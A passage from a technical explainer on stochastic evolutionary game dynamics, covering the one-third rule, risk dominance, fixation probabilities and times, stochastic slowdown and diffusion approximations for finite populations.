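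The approximation is good only if s is small compared with 1/N. A w of 0.1 is weak selection in the population of ten, where the approximation gives 13.7% for the lone defector and the exact value is 14.0%. It is not weak selection in the population of a hundred, where the approximation gives 4.4% for the lone defector instead of 6.6%, and an impossible −2.4% for the lone cooperator.

### The one-third rule

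Under weak selection, a newcomer's fixation probability exceeds the neutral 1/N if P·N > Q. Nowak and colleagues wrote the condition out as

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

In a large population it reduces to a + 2b > c + 2d. For a coordination game, rearranging this as a − c > 2(d − b) and comparing it with the formula for x* gives the condition

x* < 1/3.

A lone newcomer in a coordination game always starts at a disadvantage. Under the one-third rule, weak selection still favours its takeover if the disadvantage ends before its strategy reaches a third of the population. In the coordination game of the first section's table, the disadvantage ends at x* = 2/9, so weak selection favours A's takeover in large populations. By the exact condition, it does so in populations of seven or more.

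Nowak and colleagues applied the condition to tit-for-tat and unconditional defection. They used the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In a large population, weak selection favours a lone tit-for-tat player if pairs play more than three rounds on average. This threshold rises to 6.75 rounds in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three. Tit-for-tat needs more rounds in small populations because its user gives a relatively large advantage to the few defectors it competes with.

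The one third comes from the weights N − 1, N − 2, …, 1 in the weak-selection formula. *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) shows that these weights are proportional to the average number of times the count of A users changes from each value j, starting from a single A user and without selection. The count reaches j with probability 1/j. Once there, it leaves j an average of 2j(N − j)/N times before one strategy has won, counting every return. Multiplying the two gives 2(N − j)/N changes from j per attempted invasion. In a population of 100, that is 1.98 changes when A has one user, one when it has fifty, and 0.02 when it has ninety-nine. The average falls as j grows because most invasions fail while A is rare, and few reach the higher numbers.

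Payoffs influence the outcome only when the composition changes, so these counts measure how much each composition matters. They fall linearly from a maximum when A has few users to almost zero when nearly everyone uses A, and the average share of A, weighted by these counts, is one third. Averaged over an invasion attempt, individuals of both types therefore meet A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time. Selection favours A if its average payoff, (a + 2b)/3, is larger than B's, (c + 2d)/3. In small populations the proportions differ because individuals don't meet themselves. Among ten individuals, an A user meets A in 8 of 27 encounters and a B user meets A in 11 of 27, which are exactly the proportions in the full condition above.

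The argument also covers games whose payoffs are nonlinear in the population's composition. For these games, one weights the payoff difference at each share x by 1 − x and sums over all shares.

In a coexistence game, the same inequality, a + 2b > c + 2d, becomes x* > 1/3. A does better than B below x*, so it does better at a share of one third whenever x* is above one third. Traulsen and Hauert put the threshold at two thirds, but that contradicts their own formula. Either way, a takeover in such a game takes extremely long in a large population.

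### Stronger selection and larger populations

The one-third rule depends on selection being weak relative to 1/N, and not merely weak. For the coordination game with x* = 2/9 and a population of 100, the Fermi process gives the following chances for a lone user of A:

| Selection intensity β | Fixation probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% |
| 0.1 | 1.27% |
| 0.42 | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.37% |

Selection favours A up to β ≈ 0.42 and opposes it beyond that. When β is large, the newcomer rarely survives the early phase, when it earns less, and its later gains cannot make up for this. The fixation probability has at most one maximum or minimum as the selection intensity varies (*Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, 2014). Ohtsuki and colleagues showed that the threshold for x* is at most one third. It falls from this value towards zero as the product of N and w rises.

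The condition for selection to favour a newcomer depends on whether the limit of weak selection or the limit of large population size is taken first. *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory* (Sample and Allen, 2016) works out both orders for the Moran process. If selection becomes weak first and the population then grows, the one-third rule holds. If the population grows first, selection favours a newcomer when b > d and a + b ≥ c + d, apart from borderline cases with equal payoffs. In this order, a newcomer in a coordination game has practically no chance of taking over and is never favoured, while in coexistence games the threshold for x* moves from one third to one half.

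The two orders give different answers even without a game. If A has a small constant fitness advantage S, its fixation probability is approximately 1/N + S/2 in the first case and S in the second. The first is more accurate when N times the selection intensity is well below 1, and the second when it is well above 1.

### Which newcomer does better against the other

A different test of a strategy is whether its lone newcomers succeed more often against the other strategy than the other way round. In the coordination game above, this asks whether ρ_A is larger than ρ_B, and neither needs to exceed 1/N. The ratio ρ_B/ρ_A is the product of all the r_i. Under weak selection it is approximately 1 − s(δ_1 + … + δ_{N−1}), and here every composition has the same weight. The sum is

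δ_1 + … + δ_{N−1} = [N(a + b − c − d) − 2(a − d)] / 2.

In a large population, A therefore has the higher fixation probability if a + b > c + d. In a coordination game, this is equivalent to x* < 1/2. Economists call such a strategy risk-dominant, a term from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. It is the better choice for a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to play either strategy.

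Under weak selection, in coordination games with x* between one third and two thirds, a lone newcomer of either strategy is less likely to take over than a neutral one. The risk-dominant strategy is still harder to displace. If x* is 0.4, for example, B newcomers take over less often than A newcomers.

Unlike the one-third rule, the comparison between the two strategies does not need weak selection under the linear or the Fermi rule. The proof pairs the composition with i users of A with the one with N − i users. Because the payoff difference is a straight line,

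δ_i + δ_{N−i} = u·N + 2v,

which is the same number for every i. Call it λ. Under both copying rules r_i depends only on δ_i, falls as δ_i rises, and turns into its reciprocal when δ_i changes sign. For the linear rule, for example,

r_i = (1 − w·δ_i/Δ_max) / (1 + w·δ_i/Δ_max).

If λ = 0, then δ_{N−i} = −δ_i, so r_i × r_{N−i} = 1 for every pair, the whole product is 1, and the two strategies have equal fixation probabilities. If λ is positive, δ_{N−i} is larger than −δ_i, so every pair multiplies to less than 1. When N is even, the composition with N/2 users has no partner, but its payoff difference is λ/2, so its ratio is also below 1. Hence ρ_B < ρ_A. If λ is negative, ρ_B > ρ_A. The argument does not depend on the size of w or β.

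Written in terms of payoffs, λ > 0 means that

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved that this condition holds for any process in which payoffs add up over encounters and only payoff differences affect copying. They also extended it to populations with mutation. To show the effect of population size, they use the payoffs a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1. Whatever the selection intensity, B newcomers are more likely to take over in populations of up to 17, A newcomers are more likely to do so in populations of 19 or more, and the two have equal chances at 18.

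The Moran process with its usual linear fitness does not meet the second requirement, because its r_i is the ratio of the two fitnesses. Consider a coordination game with a = 4.1, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2. A is risk-dominant, and the linear and Fermi rules give it the higher fixation probability in a population of 100 at any selection intensity. But in the Moran process with w = 1, a lone B is about 180 times as likely to take over as a lone A. When the ratios are multiplied, a drop in payoff changes the product more than an equal gain does, so the strategy whose payoff varies less with the population's composition, here B, has an advantage. At weak selection this difference vanishes and the Moran process also favours A.

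### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if a small minority using another strategy cannot spread against it. For two strategies, B is stable if d > b, or if d = b and c > a. This definition assumes an infinite population, so it leaves out takeovers by chance.

Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed two conditions for B to be stable in a population of size N. Selection must oppose the invasion of B, meaning that a lone user of A has a lower fitness than the users of B. It must also oppose the replacement of B, meaning that ρ_A is below 1/N. Under weak selection these conditions are

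b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2) and a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

In a population of two, both conditions reduce to b < c. In a large population, they become b < d and x* > 1/3, and the second condition makes the new definition stricter than the old one. In small populations, meeting the old definition is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the new one.

In the coordination game with x* = 2/9, which strategy is stable depends on the population size. Both strategies are stable under the classical definition. Under the finite-population conditions, only B is stable in populations of two or three, both are stable at four and five, and only A is stable from seven upwards. At six, A newcomers do exactly as well as neutral ones. Nowak and colleagues also give an example in which B dominates A in the usual sense, yet only A is stable in populations of up to 17, and A remains stable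 until the population reaches 22.

They also calculated how weakly a classically stable strategy can be protected. Suppose that b = 1, d = 2, c = 0 and fitness equals payoff, so that a lone A earns about half as much as the B users around it. For any given population size, A still takes over with a probability close to one third if a is large enough. The outcome depends almost entirely on the first change in the number of A users, because two A users earn so much from each other that they are almost certain to win. For fixed payoffs, however, the probability falls to zero as the population grows, so here again the answer depends on whether a or the population size goes to its limit first.

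Selection can favour or oppose invasion and replacement separately for each strategy, which would allow sixteen combinations. Taylor and colleagues showed that eight of them can occur, compared with three types of selection in an infinite population, and that the same payoffs can produce several of the eight at different population sizes. Antal and Scheuring list five because they count combinations that differ only in the names of the strategies as one.

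The second condition rests on the one-third rule and has the same limitation. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* points out that the finite-population criterion becomes equivalent to the classical one under strong selection.

### Results that hold for every copying rule

The three processes considered so far agree at weak selection, and this raises the question of whether the agreement is a coincidence. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, examined it for every process in which an individual copies its model with probability g(βz), where z is the model's payoff minus its own and g is any smooth function that never decreases. They found

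ρ_A ≈ 1/N + C_1·β + C_2·β²,

where C_1 is the weak-selection term above multiplied by κ = 2g′(0)/g(0), and C_2 contains κ². Here g(0) is the probability of copying someone who does equally well, and g′(0) is the steepness of the curve at that point. Since β appears only in the combination κβ, a change of copying function has the same effect as a change of selection intensity. Two copying functions that agree to first order also agree to second order, and differences begin with β³. That explains why the linear and Fermi rules gave almost the same 14.04% for the lone defector.

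György Szabó and Christoph Hauert used a version of the Fermi rule with an extra constant that lowers g(0), the probability of copying at equal payoffs. According to the formula, this raises κ, up to twice its usual value. Individuals then copy less often, but payoffs account for a larger share of the copying, so the better strategy is more likely to win.

The result does not cover two kinds of copying function. If g(0) = 0, as under the rule of copying only those who do better, the fixation probability is 0 or 1 however small β is, so there is no weak-selection limit. If g is flat at zero, the terms in β and β² disappear and the one-third rule can fail. Wu and colleagues give the example g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z³)), which is the Fermi rule with the payoff difference cubed. Small differences near the balance point then have almost no effect on copying, and large ones have more. For a large population,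 their formula gives a threshold for x* of about 0.377 instead of one third. Risk dominance is more robust, because r_i is g(−βδ_i)/g(βδ_i) for any copying function that is positive everywhere and increasing. This ratio becomes its reciprocal when δ_i changes sign, so the pairing argument still applies.

Processes based on fitness have less in common. Wu and colleagues found that all Moran processes in which fitness is an increasing function of payoff share the first-order term, if the function is not flat at zero. The second-order term depends on the function's curvature and on the payoffs themselves, not just on their differences. Exponential fitness is the exception, because the ratio of two exponentials depends only on the difference between the payoffs.

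Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2015), in *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different*, asked when a fitness-based process and a pairwise comparison process have the same fixation probabilities for every game and every selection intensity. If the probabilities of copying at payoff differences z and −z add up to 1, as they do under the linear and Fermi rules, the only such pair is the Moran process with exponential fitness and the Fermi process. Other pairs can differ widely under strong selection. For example, if A always earns 2 and B always earns 1, a lone A among ten individuals is practically certain to take over under the Fermi process when the selection intensity β is very large. Under the Moran process with fitness 1 + β times the payoff, A is never more than twice as fit as B, so the lone A's chance of taking over levels off at about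 50%.

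## Exact calculations of how long takeover and extinction take

Time steps in which nothing changes make up most of a population's history. They have to be included when calculating how long a takeover lasts, though not when calculating which strategy takes over.

The unconditional fixation time is the mean number of time steps until either strategy has taken over the population. The conditional fixation time is the mean over only those runs in which one particular strategy takes over.

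Let t_i be the unconditional time when A has i users. One time step passes, and the population then has i + 1, i − 1 or still i users of A, so

t_i = 1 + T−·t_{i−1} + (1 − T+ − T−)·t_i + T+·t_{i+1}, with t_0 = t_N = 0.

Apart from the 1, this is the equation for the fixation probability φ_i. Rearranging it gives

t_{i+1} − t_i = r_i × (t_i − t_{i−1}) − 1/T+.

The differences from t_2 − t_1 up to t_N − t_{N−1} add up to −t_1. Solving for t_1 yields

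t_1 = φ_1 × Σ_k Σ_l [1/T+(l)] × r_{l+1}⋯r_k,

where k runs from 1 to N − 1, l runs from 1 to k, and T+(l) is the value of T+ at l users. When l = k the product is empty and counts as 1.

For the conditional time, a time step counts only if A goes on to win the run. The quantity φ_i × t_i^A therefore obeys the same equation with φ_i in place of the 1, and the solution is

t_1^A = Σ_k Σ_l [φ_l/T+(l)] × r_{l+1}⋯r_k.

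Traulsen and Hauert give both derivations in full. The formula of Antal and Scheuring for the conditional time is easier to interpret. In the notation used here it is

t_1^A = Σ_j φ_j(1 − φ_j) / [T+(j) × (φ_{j+1} − φ_j)], with j from 1 to N − 1.

Each term is the average number of time steps that the population spends with exactly j users of A before A wins.

### A mutant without any advantage

Without selection, the results of the previous section are enough to find both times under pairwise copying. During an attempted invasion, the number of A users changes from the value j an average of 2(N − j)/N times. Each change takes an average of N²/(j(N − j)) time steps to arrive. Multiplying the two gives 2N/j time steps at j users, and adding these up over all j gives

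t_1 = 2N·H(N − 1).

Only one invasion in j gets as far as j users. The invasions that do get there spend 2N time steps at that number on average, and a successful invasion has to pass through all N − 1 of them. The conditional time is therefore

t_1^A = 2N(N − 1).

A population of 100 takes 1,035 time steps on average, or about 10 generations, to become uniform again after a mutant appears. If the mutant takes over, the average is 19,800 time steps, or 198 generations.

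The two numbers differ so much because most mutants vanish quickly. Half disappear the first time their number changes, after about one generation. The 99% that fail last 8.5 generations on average, including a few that become common before they die out. The 1% that succeed raise the overall average only to 10.4 generations.

Comparing these times between papers is risky, because a time step means different things in different processes. The Moran process runs twice as fast without selection, so both neutral times, N·H(N − 1) and N(N − 1), are half as long. The number of changes in the population's composition is the same in both processes, averaging 3,333 for a successful neutral mutant in a population of 100. The Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of population genetics, replaces the whole population in each time step. *Stochastic slowdown in evolutionary processes* (Altrock, Gokhale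 and Traulsen, 2010) derives a conditional time of about 2N − 1 for it. In a population of 100, the conditional time is therefore 19,800 time steps (198 generations) in the copying process, 9,900 (99 generations) in the Moran process and about 199, each a full generation, in the Wright–Fisher process.

Confusing time steps with generations also gives the wrong dependence on population size N, because the neutral conditional time grows as N² in time steps but as N in generations.

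### Both strategies take equally long

Antal and Scheuring proved that in any game between two strategies, a lone A that takes over needs the same average time as a lone B that takes over, even if one strategy takes over far more often.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in a population of three, with w = 0.1, shows why. Until one strategy takes over, there are either one or two defectors, and each visit to either number lasts 4.5 time steps on average. For a lone defector to take over, the number of defectors must rise from one to two and then to three, which takes 9 time steps on average without detours. The number may also fall from two back to one, with probability 7/15, and then return to two, with probability 8/15. Each such detour has probability 56/225 and adds 9 time steps on average. Runs that end in takeover contain 0.33 detours on average, which brings the mean takeover time to 11.98 time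 steps.

For a lone cooperator to take over, the number of defectors must fall from two to one and then to zero. Any detour on the way goes from one defector up to two and back, so it involves the same two probabilities as the defector's detours, in the opposite order, and the total is again 11.98. The defector succeeds in 37.9% of attempts and the cooperator in 29.0%, but successful takeovers last about four generations on average in both cases.

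The general proof relies on reversing runs. Reversing a run in which A goes from one user to N gives a run of the same length in which B goes from one user to N. In the original run, the population steps from j to j + 1 users of A exactly once more than it steps back. Reversal therefore replaces one factor T+ with one factor T− at every j and leaves the other factors in the run's probability unchanged. This multiplies the probability of every run by the same factor, r_1·r_2⋯r_{N−1}, which equals ρ_B/ρ_A, so the factor cancels from the average takeover time. The proof covers the whole distribution of takeover times as well as the mean.

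*The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (Altrock, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) found numerically that the time spent at each composition seemed to be the same whichever newcomer wins. This must be true, because a run and its reverse pass through the same compositions and stay equally long at each.

The symmetry requires that only one individual changes at a time and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs*, Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo (2026) trace it to population geneticists Takeo Maruyama and Motoo Kimura. They show that when individuals replace only their neighbours in a network, the symmetry holds in the Moran process only if the network connects everyone to everyone or forms a ring.

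### How the time grows with the population

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 0.1, a winning defector in a population of ten needs 17.8 generations, almost the same as the 18 of a neutral mutant. In larger populations the advantage shows:

| Population | Defector (or cooperator) wins after | Neutral mutant wins after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.8 generations | 18 generations |
| 100 | 134 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 283 | 1,998 |
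| 10,000 | 423 | 19,998 |

The cooperator's takeover times are very short, even though it wins only about once in 12,800 attempts in a population of 100, because a strategy at a constant disadvantage can win only through a run of luck, and a slow run is even less likely than a fast one.

When individuals copy only those who do better, a defector in a population of ten needs 139 generations to take over instead of 18, because a cooperator who meets it copies it only 4% of the time.

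Takeover and extinction times depend much more on the type of game than on the details of the copying rule. The next table uses the Fermi process with β = 1 and three games in which the largest payoff lead is 1, so individuals copy a better strategy with a probability of at most 73%. In the dominance game, A always earns 2 and B always earns 1. In the coordination game, each player earns 2 if the two strategies match and 1 if they differ. In the coexistence game, each player earns 1 if they match and 2 if they differ.

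| Game | Chance that a lone A wins, N = 100 | Time if it wins, N = 10 | Time if it wins, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1% | 18 generations | 198 generations |
| Dominance | 63% | 10 | 20 |
| Coordination | 1 in a trillion | 11 | 32 |
| Coexistence | 31% | 44 | 65 billion |

Antal and Scheuring calculated how the conditional fixation time, the average time a single mutant needs to take over given that it succeeds, grows with population size N in the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff. In large populations, it grows like N ln N time steps, or ln N generations, in dominance and coordination games, and exponentially with N in coexistence games. If the two strategies have equal payoffs when one of them is rare but not when the other is, it grows like N^(3/2) time steps, between N ln N and the N² of a neutral mutant.

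A dominant strategy spreads roughly exponentially while it is rare, so the time to become common is proportional to ln N. The last users of the losing strategy then decline roughly exponentially, which takes another multiple of ln N. Antal and Scheuring put the total at about

[a/(a − c) + d/(b − d)] × N ln N time steps.

For the dominance game with payoffs 2, 5, 1 and 3, the bracket is 3.5, so doubling a large population adds only about 2.4 generations to the takeover time.

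In a coordination game, selection opposes a new strategy until it reaches the unstable equilibrium. The strategy rarely gets that far, but when it does, its rise is quick because it takes only as long as the corresponding decline. Nowak and colleagues had shown that selection can favour tit-for-tat invading a population of defectors, but not how long the invasion would take. Antal and Scheuring used the equal speed of rise and decline to show that it is faster than under drift alone.

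Extinction is slow in coexistence games because selection pulls the population back to the balance point from both sides. A strategy can die out only through a long series of chance steps against this pull, and the series gets longer as the population grows. In the game shown in the table, each additional individual multiplies the time to extinction by about 1.28. With 50 individuals it takes about 350,000 generations, and with 100 it takes 65 billion.

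One of the strategies is still certain to die out. But if a generation lasted an hour, 65 billion of them would take more than seven million years, and by then the payoffs and the population would have changed many times. For practical purposes the two strategies coexist, as the replicator equation predicts. In a population of ten, however, coexistence in the game of the table lasts 44 generations, so the prediction that it is permanent is wrong. The strength of selection matters as much as the size of the population. Halving β to 0.5 cuts the 65 billion generations to about 650,000.

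Small populations can break the pattern. Antal and Scheuring studied a coexistence game with b = 4, c = 3 and d = 1, and let a approach 3, the value at which A would dominate. The closer a is to 3, the larger the population has to be before takeover time starts to grow exponentially, and below that size takeover can be faster than under neutral drift. They also computed the time for about 50,000 random sets of payoffs at each population size from 2 to 100. In all coordination games, takeover was at least as fast as under drift. Whenever selection favoured takeover both by a single A and by a single B, takeover was at least as slow as under drift. They could not prove either rule and stated both as conjectures.

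### Weak selection

For small β, the exact sums simplify drastically. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, expanded them for the Fermi process and found

t_1 ≈ 2N·H(N − 1) + β × v·N(N − 1 − H(N − 1))

t_1^A ≈ 2N(N − 1) − β × u·N(N − 1)(N² + N − 6)/18.

Here u and v are the slope and the constant of the payoff difference u·i + v. The unconditional time depends only on v and the conditional time only on u. Because the linear rule agrees with the Fermi rule at weak selection if β = 2w/Δ_max, the local update process has

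t_1 ≈ 2N·H(N − 1) + (2w/Δ_max) × v·N(N − 1 − H(N − 1))

t_1^A ≈ 2N(N − 1) − (w/Δ_max) × u·N(N − 1)(N² + N − 6)/9.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with N = 10 and w = 0.1, v is 0.611 and u is zero. The first formula raises the unconditional time from 56.6 to 61.6 time steps, compared with an exact value of 61.3. The second formula leaves the conditional time at 180 time steps, compared with an exact value of 178.3.

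The unconditional time depends on v because most invasions fail while A is rare, when almost all encounters are with users of B. In a large population v is close to b − d, which does not depend on the payoffs a and c.

The constant v drops out of the conditional time because that time is the same for both newcomers. When B is the newcomer and has j users, its lead over A is u·j − (u·N + v), which has the same slope as A's lead but a different constant. The two times can be equal in every game only if a correction linear in u and v does not contain v.

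The correction terms for the Moran process are different but depend on u and v in the same way. As a fraction of the neutral time, its correction to the conditional time is N/(N + 3) times the one for the Fermi process, so the two are nearly equal in a large population. As with fixation probabilities, the approximations hold only if β is small compared with 1/N.

The sign of v means that selection lengthens the unconditional time if A dominates, because some mutants survive that would otherwise have vanished within a few generations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with 100 individuals, w = 0.1 raises this time from 10.4 to 14.4 generations. Stronger selection eventually shortens it again. Under the Fermi process with infinite β, it exactly equals its value without selection, 2N·H(N − 1) time steps.

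### When an advantage delays the winner

Under weak selection the conditional time is longer than the neutral one whenever u is negative, that is, when

b − d > a − c.

This is true of every coexistence game. It is also true when A dominates, if A's fitness advantage over B shrinks as A spreads. A mutant that is fitter than its rivals whatever the mix of the population can therefore take longer to spread to everyone than a neutral mutant. Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen named this effect stochastic slowdown. Antal and Scheuring's calculations had already included cases of it, in dominance games where c is only slightly smaller than a.

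Altrock, Traulsen and Galla use a model with four individuals to show why an advantage can lengthen the average time to takeover. The number of mutants goes up or down by one in every time step, with equal probability, except that a lone mutant may have an advantage. Without the advantage, a single mutant takes over in one of four runs, and those runs last 5 time steps on average. If a lone mutant always increases to two, it takes over in every run, but the runs last 9 time steps on average. Without the advantage, half of the runs that fall back to a single mutant go extinct in the next step and are left out of the average. With the advantage, all of these runs continue until takeover, and their longer times raise the average.

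In a game, the selective advantage is spread over all compositions, and the effect is smaller. The 2012 paper examines a Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 0, b = 5, c = −0.1 and d = 1 in a population of 20, under a Moran process with exponential fitness. A lone defector's payoff exceeds the cooperators' by 4.1, but when only one cooperator is left, the difference is 0.36. A neutral mutant needs 380 time steps to take over. As β rises from zero, the defector's takeover time first rises to about 4% above the neutral value, returns to it at β ≈ 0.07, and falls to 81% below it under very strong selection.

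When a mutant is neutral, the population spends the same time at every number of mutants. Under weak selection, it spends less time than this when defectors are few and their advantage is large, but more time when defectors are many and their advantage is small. The added time exceeds the time saved, so takeover is slower than in the neutral case. As selection becomes stronger, the population spends less time at more and more of the compositions, until takeover is faster than in the neutral case.

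The delay can be much larger in processes designed to produce it. Altrock and colleagues modelled a mutant that is fitter only up to a certain number of users and neutral beyond it. In a population of 20 with the threshold at 11, the mutant took up to 10% longer to take over than a neutral one. Lower thresholds led to longer delays, up to 400%. The range of β in which slowdown occurs shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but if the threshold stays at the same share of the population, the largest relative delay hardly depends on N. The effect also occurs in the Wright–Fisher process, which replaces the whole population at once, so it does not depend on changing one individual at a time.

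In small populations, coexistence games can slow takeover at some selection strengths and speed it up at others. With a = 0, b = 1.2, c = 0.1 and d = 1 in a population of 30, Altrock and colleagues found that takeover is slower than neutral when β is small and faster than neutral when β is intermediate, and that the takeover time grows without limit as β increases further.

Slowdown may be hard to find in nature. At selection this weak, drift dominates each run, so a delay of a few per cent shows up only in the average over very many runs. In 2012, Altrock, Traulsen and Galla knew of no experiment that had found it, and said there had been little reason to look until then.

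### The spread around the mean

All these times are averages, and individual runs vary widely around them. For a neutral mutant in a population of 100, the unconditional time has a mean of 10 generations and a standard deviation more than three times as large.

Successful takeovers vary less, but still a lot. Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla (2015), in *When the mean is not enough*, calculated the complete distribution of the times under the linear rule. They built on a theorem that mathematicians attribute to Samuel Karlin and James McGregor. Starting from a single mutant, the time to a takeover has the same distribution as the sum of N − 1 independent waiting times, each of them exponentially distributed like the time until a radioactive atom decays. These waiting times do not correspond to particular numbers of users, but they make the spread easy to calculate. For a neutral mutant their means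 are

2N²/(j(j − 1)) time steps, with j from 2 to N.

The mean waits add up to 2N(N − 1) time steps, as they should. In a population of 100, this total is 198 generations. The longest wait has a mean of 100 generations and the next longest 33, so a single random wait accounts for much of the variation in the total time, which has a standard deviation of 108 generations.

Ashcroft and colleagues tested their formulas against a million simulated runs for each of several games, starting with ten mutants among 100 individuals. The distributions were broad, with a long tail of slow takeovers, so the mean did not represent a typical run well. When takeover is rare or slow, their calculation takes far less computing time than simulation. Its computing time grows with the cube of the population size N, while the time needed to simulate a coexistence game grows exponentially with N.

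Averages are most misleading in coexistence games. In the table's game with N = 100, about 38% of lone A mutants vanish within a few generations. In the other runs, A becomes established and coexists with the other strategy for 65 billion generations on average. The mean over all runs, about 40 billion generations, is typical of neither group. The long runs also vary greatly in length. Because the population keeps returning to the balance point, the chance of losing one strategy is practically the same in every generation, and about a tenth of these runs end within a tenth of their mean time.

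*Fitness dependence of the fixation-time distribution for evolutionary dynamics on graphs* (2018) shows that, in a Moran process where everyone can replace everyone, the distribution of takeover times stays asymmetric in large populations even under a constant fitness advantage. It approaches a combination of two Gumbel distributions, which describe the latest of many random arrival times. The two distributions reflect the slow phases at the start and end of a takeover, when one type has only a few members. If individuals sit in a row and replace only their neighbours, the mutants form a block that grows at its edges at a steady average pace, and the distribution of takeover times approaches a symmetric bell curve.

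## Large-population approximations and where they fail

The exact formulas for takeover probabilities and times are easy to compute but hard to interpret. For a population of 1,000, the double sum for the fixation time has about half a million terms, and it does not generalise to three or more strategies. The usual alternative treats the share of strategy A in a large population as a continuous quantity that changes through selection and random fluctuations. This approximation also connects the random copying process to the replicator equation. It is very accurate for some questions but badly wrong for others.

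### From copying events to a continuous equation

Imagine a very large number of populations that all start with the same composition, and let P_i(τ) be the fraction of them that have i users of A after τ time steps. One time step later this fraction has changed by

P_i(τ+1) − P_i(τ) = P_{i−1}·T+(i−1) + P_{i+1}·T−(i+1) − P_i·[T+(i) + T−(i)].

The master equation describes how the probability of having i individuals with a given strategy changes over time. It adds the probability flowing in from the two neighbouring compositions, i − 1 and i + 1, and subtracts the probability flowing out. The equation is exact, but a population of 100 needs 101 such equations, all coupled.

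If N is large, neighbouring compositions have almost the same probability, and derivatives can replace the differences between them. In their 2005 paper, Traulsen and colleagues wrote x = i/N for the share of A, measured time t in generations, and dropped every term smaller than 1/N. The 101 equations then become a single one for the probability density ρ of the share:

∂ρ/∂t = −∂/∂x [a(x)·ρ] + ½ ∂²/∂x² [b²(x)·ρ], with a = T+ − T− and b² = (T+ + T−)/N.

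This is a Fokker-Planck equation. The first term moves the distribution in the direction that selection favours, and the second spreads the distribution out. A time step changes the share by +1/N with probability T+ and by −1/N with probability T−, so the average change is (T+ − T−)/N and the average squared change is (T+ + T−)/N². Multiplying these by the N time steps in a generation gives a = T+ − T− and b² = (T+ + T−)/N.

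The same approximation can describe a single population instead of a cloud of them. Its share then follows a stochastic differential equation, also called a Langevin equation:

dx = a(x)·dt + b(x)·dW.

Over a short time dt, the share changes by a·dt plus a random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance b²·dt. For the local update process this becomes

dx = (w/Δ_max)·x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B)·dt + √(x(1 − x)/N)·dW.

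In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the earlier sections, with w = 0.1 and equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, selection adds about 0.8 percentage points to the defectors' share per generation. The random change per generation has a standard deviation of 5 points in a population of 100 and 0.5 points in a population of 10,000. Over many generations, the effect of selection accumulates faster than the random change, because selection always favors defectors while random changes partly cancel. In the population of 100, the accumulated effect of selection equals the standard deviation of the accumulated random change after about 36 generations.

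The random term vanishes at x = 0 and x = 1, so an extinct strategy stays extinct. Adding constant-size noise to the replicator equation would push the share below zero or above one.

The payoffs do not appear in the random term under local update or the Fermi process. *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2012) gives the general condition that the probability of a user of one strategy copying a user of another, plus the probability of the reverse, must be constant. In the Moran process, the variance is x(1 − x)/N multiplied by (f_A + f_B) and divided by the average fitness. Under weak selection, this is twice the variance under local update.

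### Two replicator equations, or more

The variance of the noise is proportional to 1/N, whereas a(x) does not shrink as N grows. In an infinite population only the selection term remains, which for the local update process is the standard replicator equation slowed by the constant w/Δ_max. For the Moran process the same limit gives

ẋ = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B) / [(1 − w)/w + π̄],

where π̄ is the average payoff in the population. This is Maynard Smith's adjusted equation with a baseline fitness added. At w = 1 the baseline disappears and the divisor is the average payoff alone. At w = 0.1 the baseline is 9, which swamps the changes in π̄ if payoffs are around 1, so within one population the two equations then differ in little more than speed.

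The large-population limits confirm that the answer to Maynard Smith's question depends on how individuals copy or reproduce, and that there are more than two candidate equations. The Fermi process has the limit ẋ = x(1 − x)·tanh[β(π_A − π_B)/2], in which the rate of change levels off when payoff differences are large. Within a single population, all three equations have the same resting points and the same direction of change everywhere. In the battle of the sexes, the dynamics depend on both the choice of equation and the population size.

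### The 2005 test

Traulsen and colleagues tested the approximation on the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier sections under strong selection (w = 0.9). They simulated populations of 200 that started with 10% defectors and averaged the results over a million runs.

The defectors' payoff lead is constant in this game, so their share x follows the replicator equation ẋ = 0.3·x(1 − x). The solution is a logistic curve, and ln[x/(1 − x)] rises by 0.3 per generation. For x to go from 10% to 50%, this quantity must rise from −2.197 to 0, which takes 2.197/0.3 ≈ 7.3 generations. The adjusted equation gives 4.3 generations for the same change, and the simulated Moran process was indeed the faster of the two by a wide margin.

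At the time when the deterministic equation gives exactly 50% defectors, the average share of defectors in simulations differed from 50% by an amount proportional to 1/N, where N is the population size. The variance between runs also shrank as 1/N. The stochastic differential equations reproduced both results.

According to the stochastic equation, the average share of defectors in a population of 200 is about one percentage point below the 50% predicted by the replicator equation, but single runs have a standard deviation of about 12 points. At this size, the replicator equation therefore predicts the average of many populations well but any one population rather poorly. Reducing the standard deviation to about one point takes a population of 20,000.

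The test was also lenient because the runs started with 20 defectors, whose chance of dying out was about four in a million. A lone defector in the same game dies out 54% of the time.

### Population size times selection intensity

The approximation gives a formula for the fixation probability as well. Starting from a share x, the probability that A takes over is

φ(x) = S(x)/S(1), where S(x) = ∫₀ˣ exp[−∫₀ʸ G(z) dz] dy and G = 2a/b².

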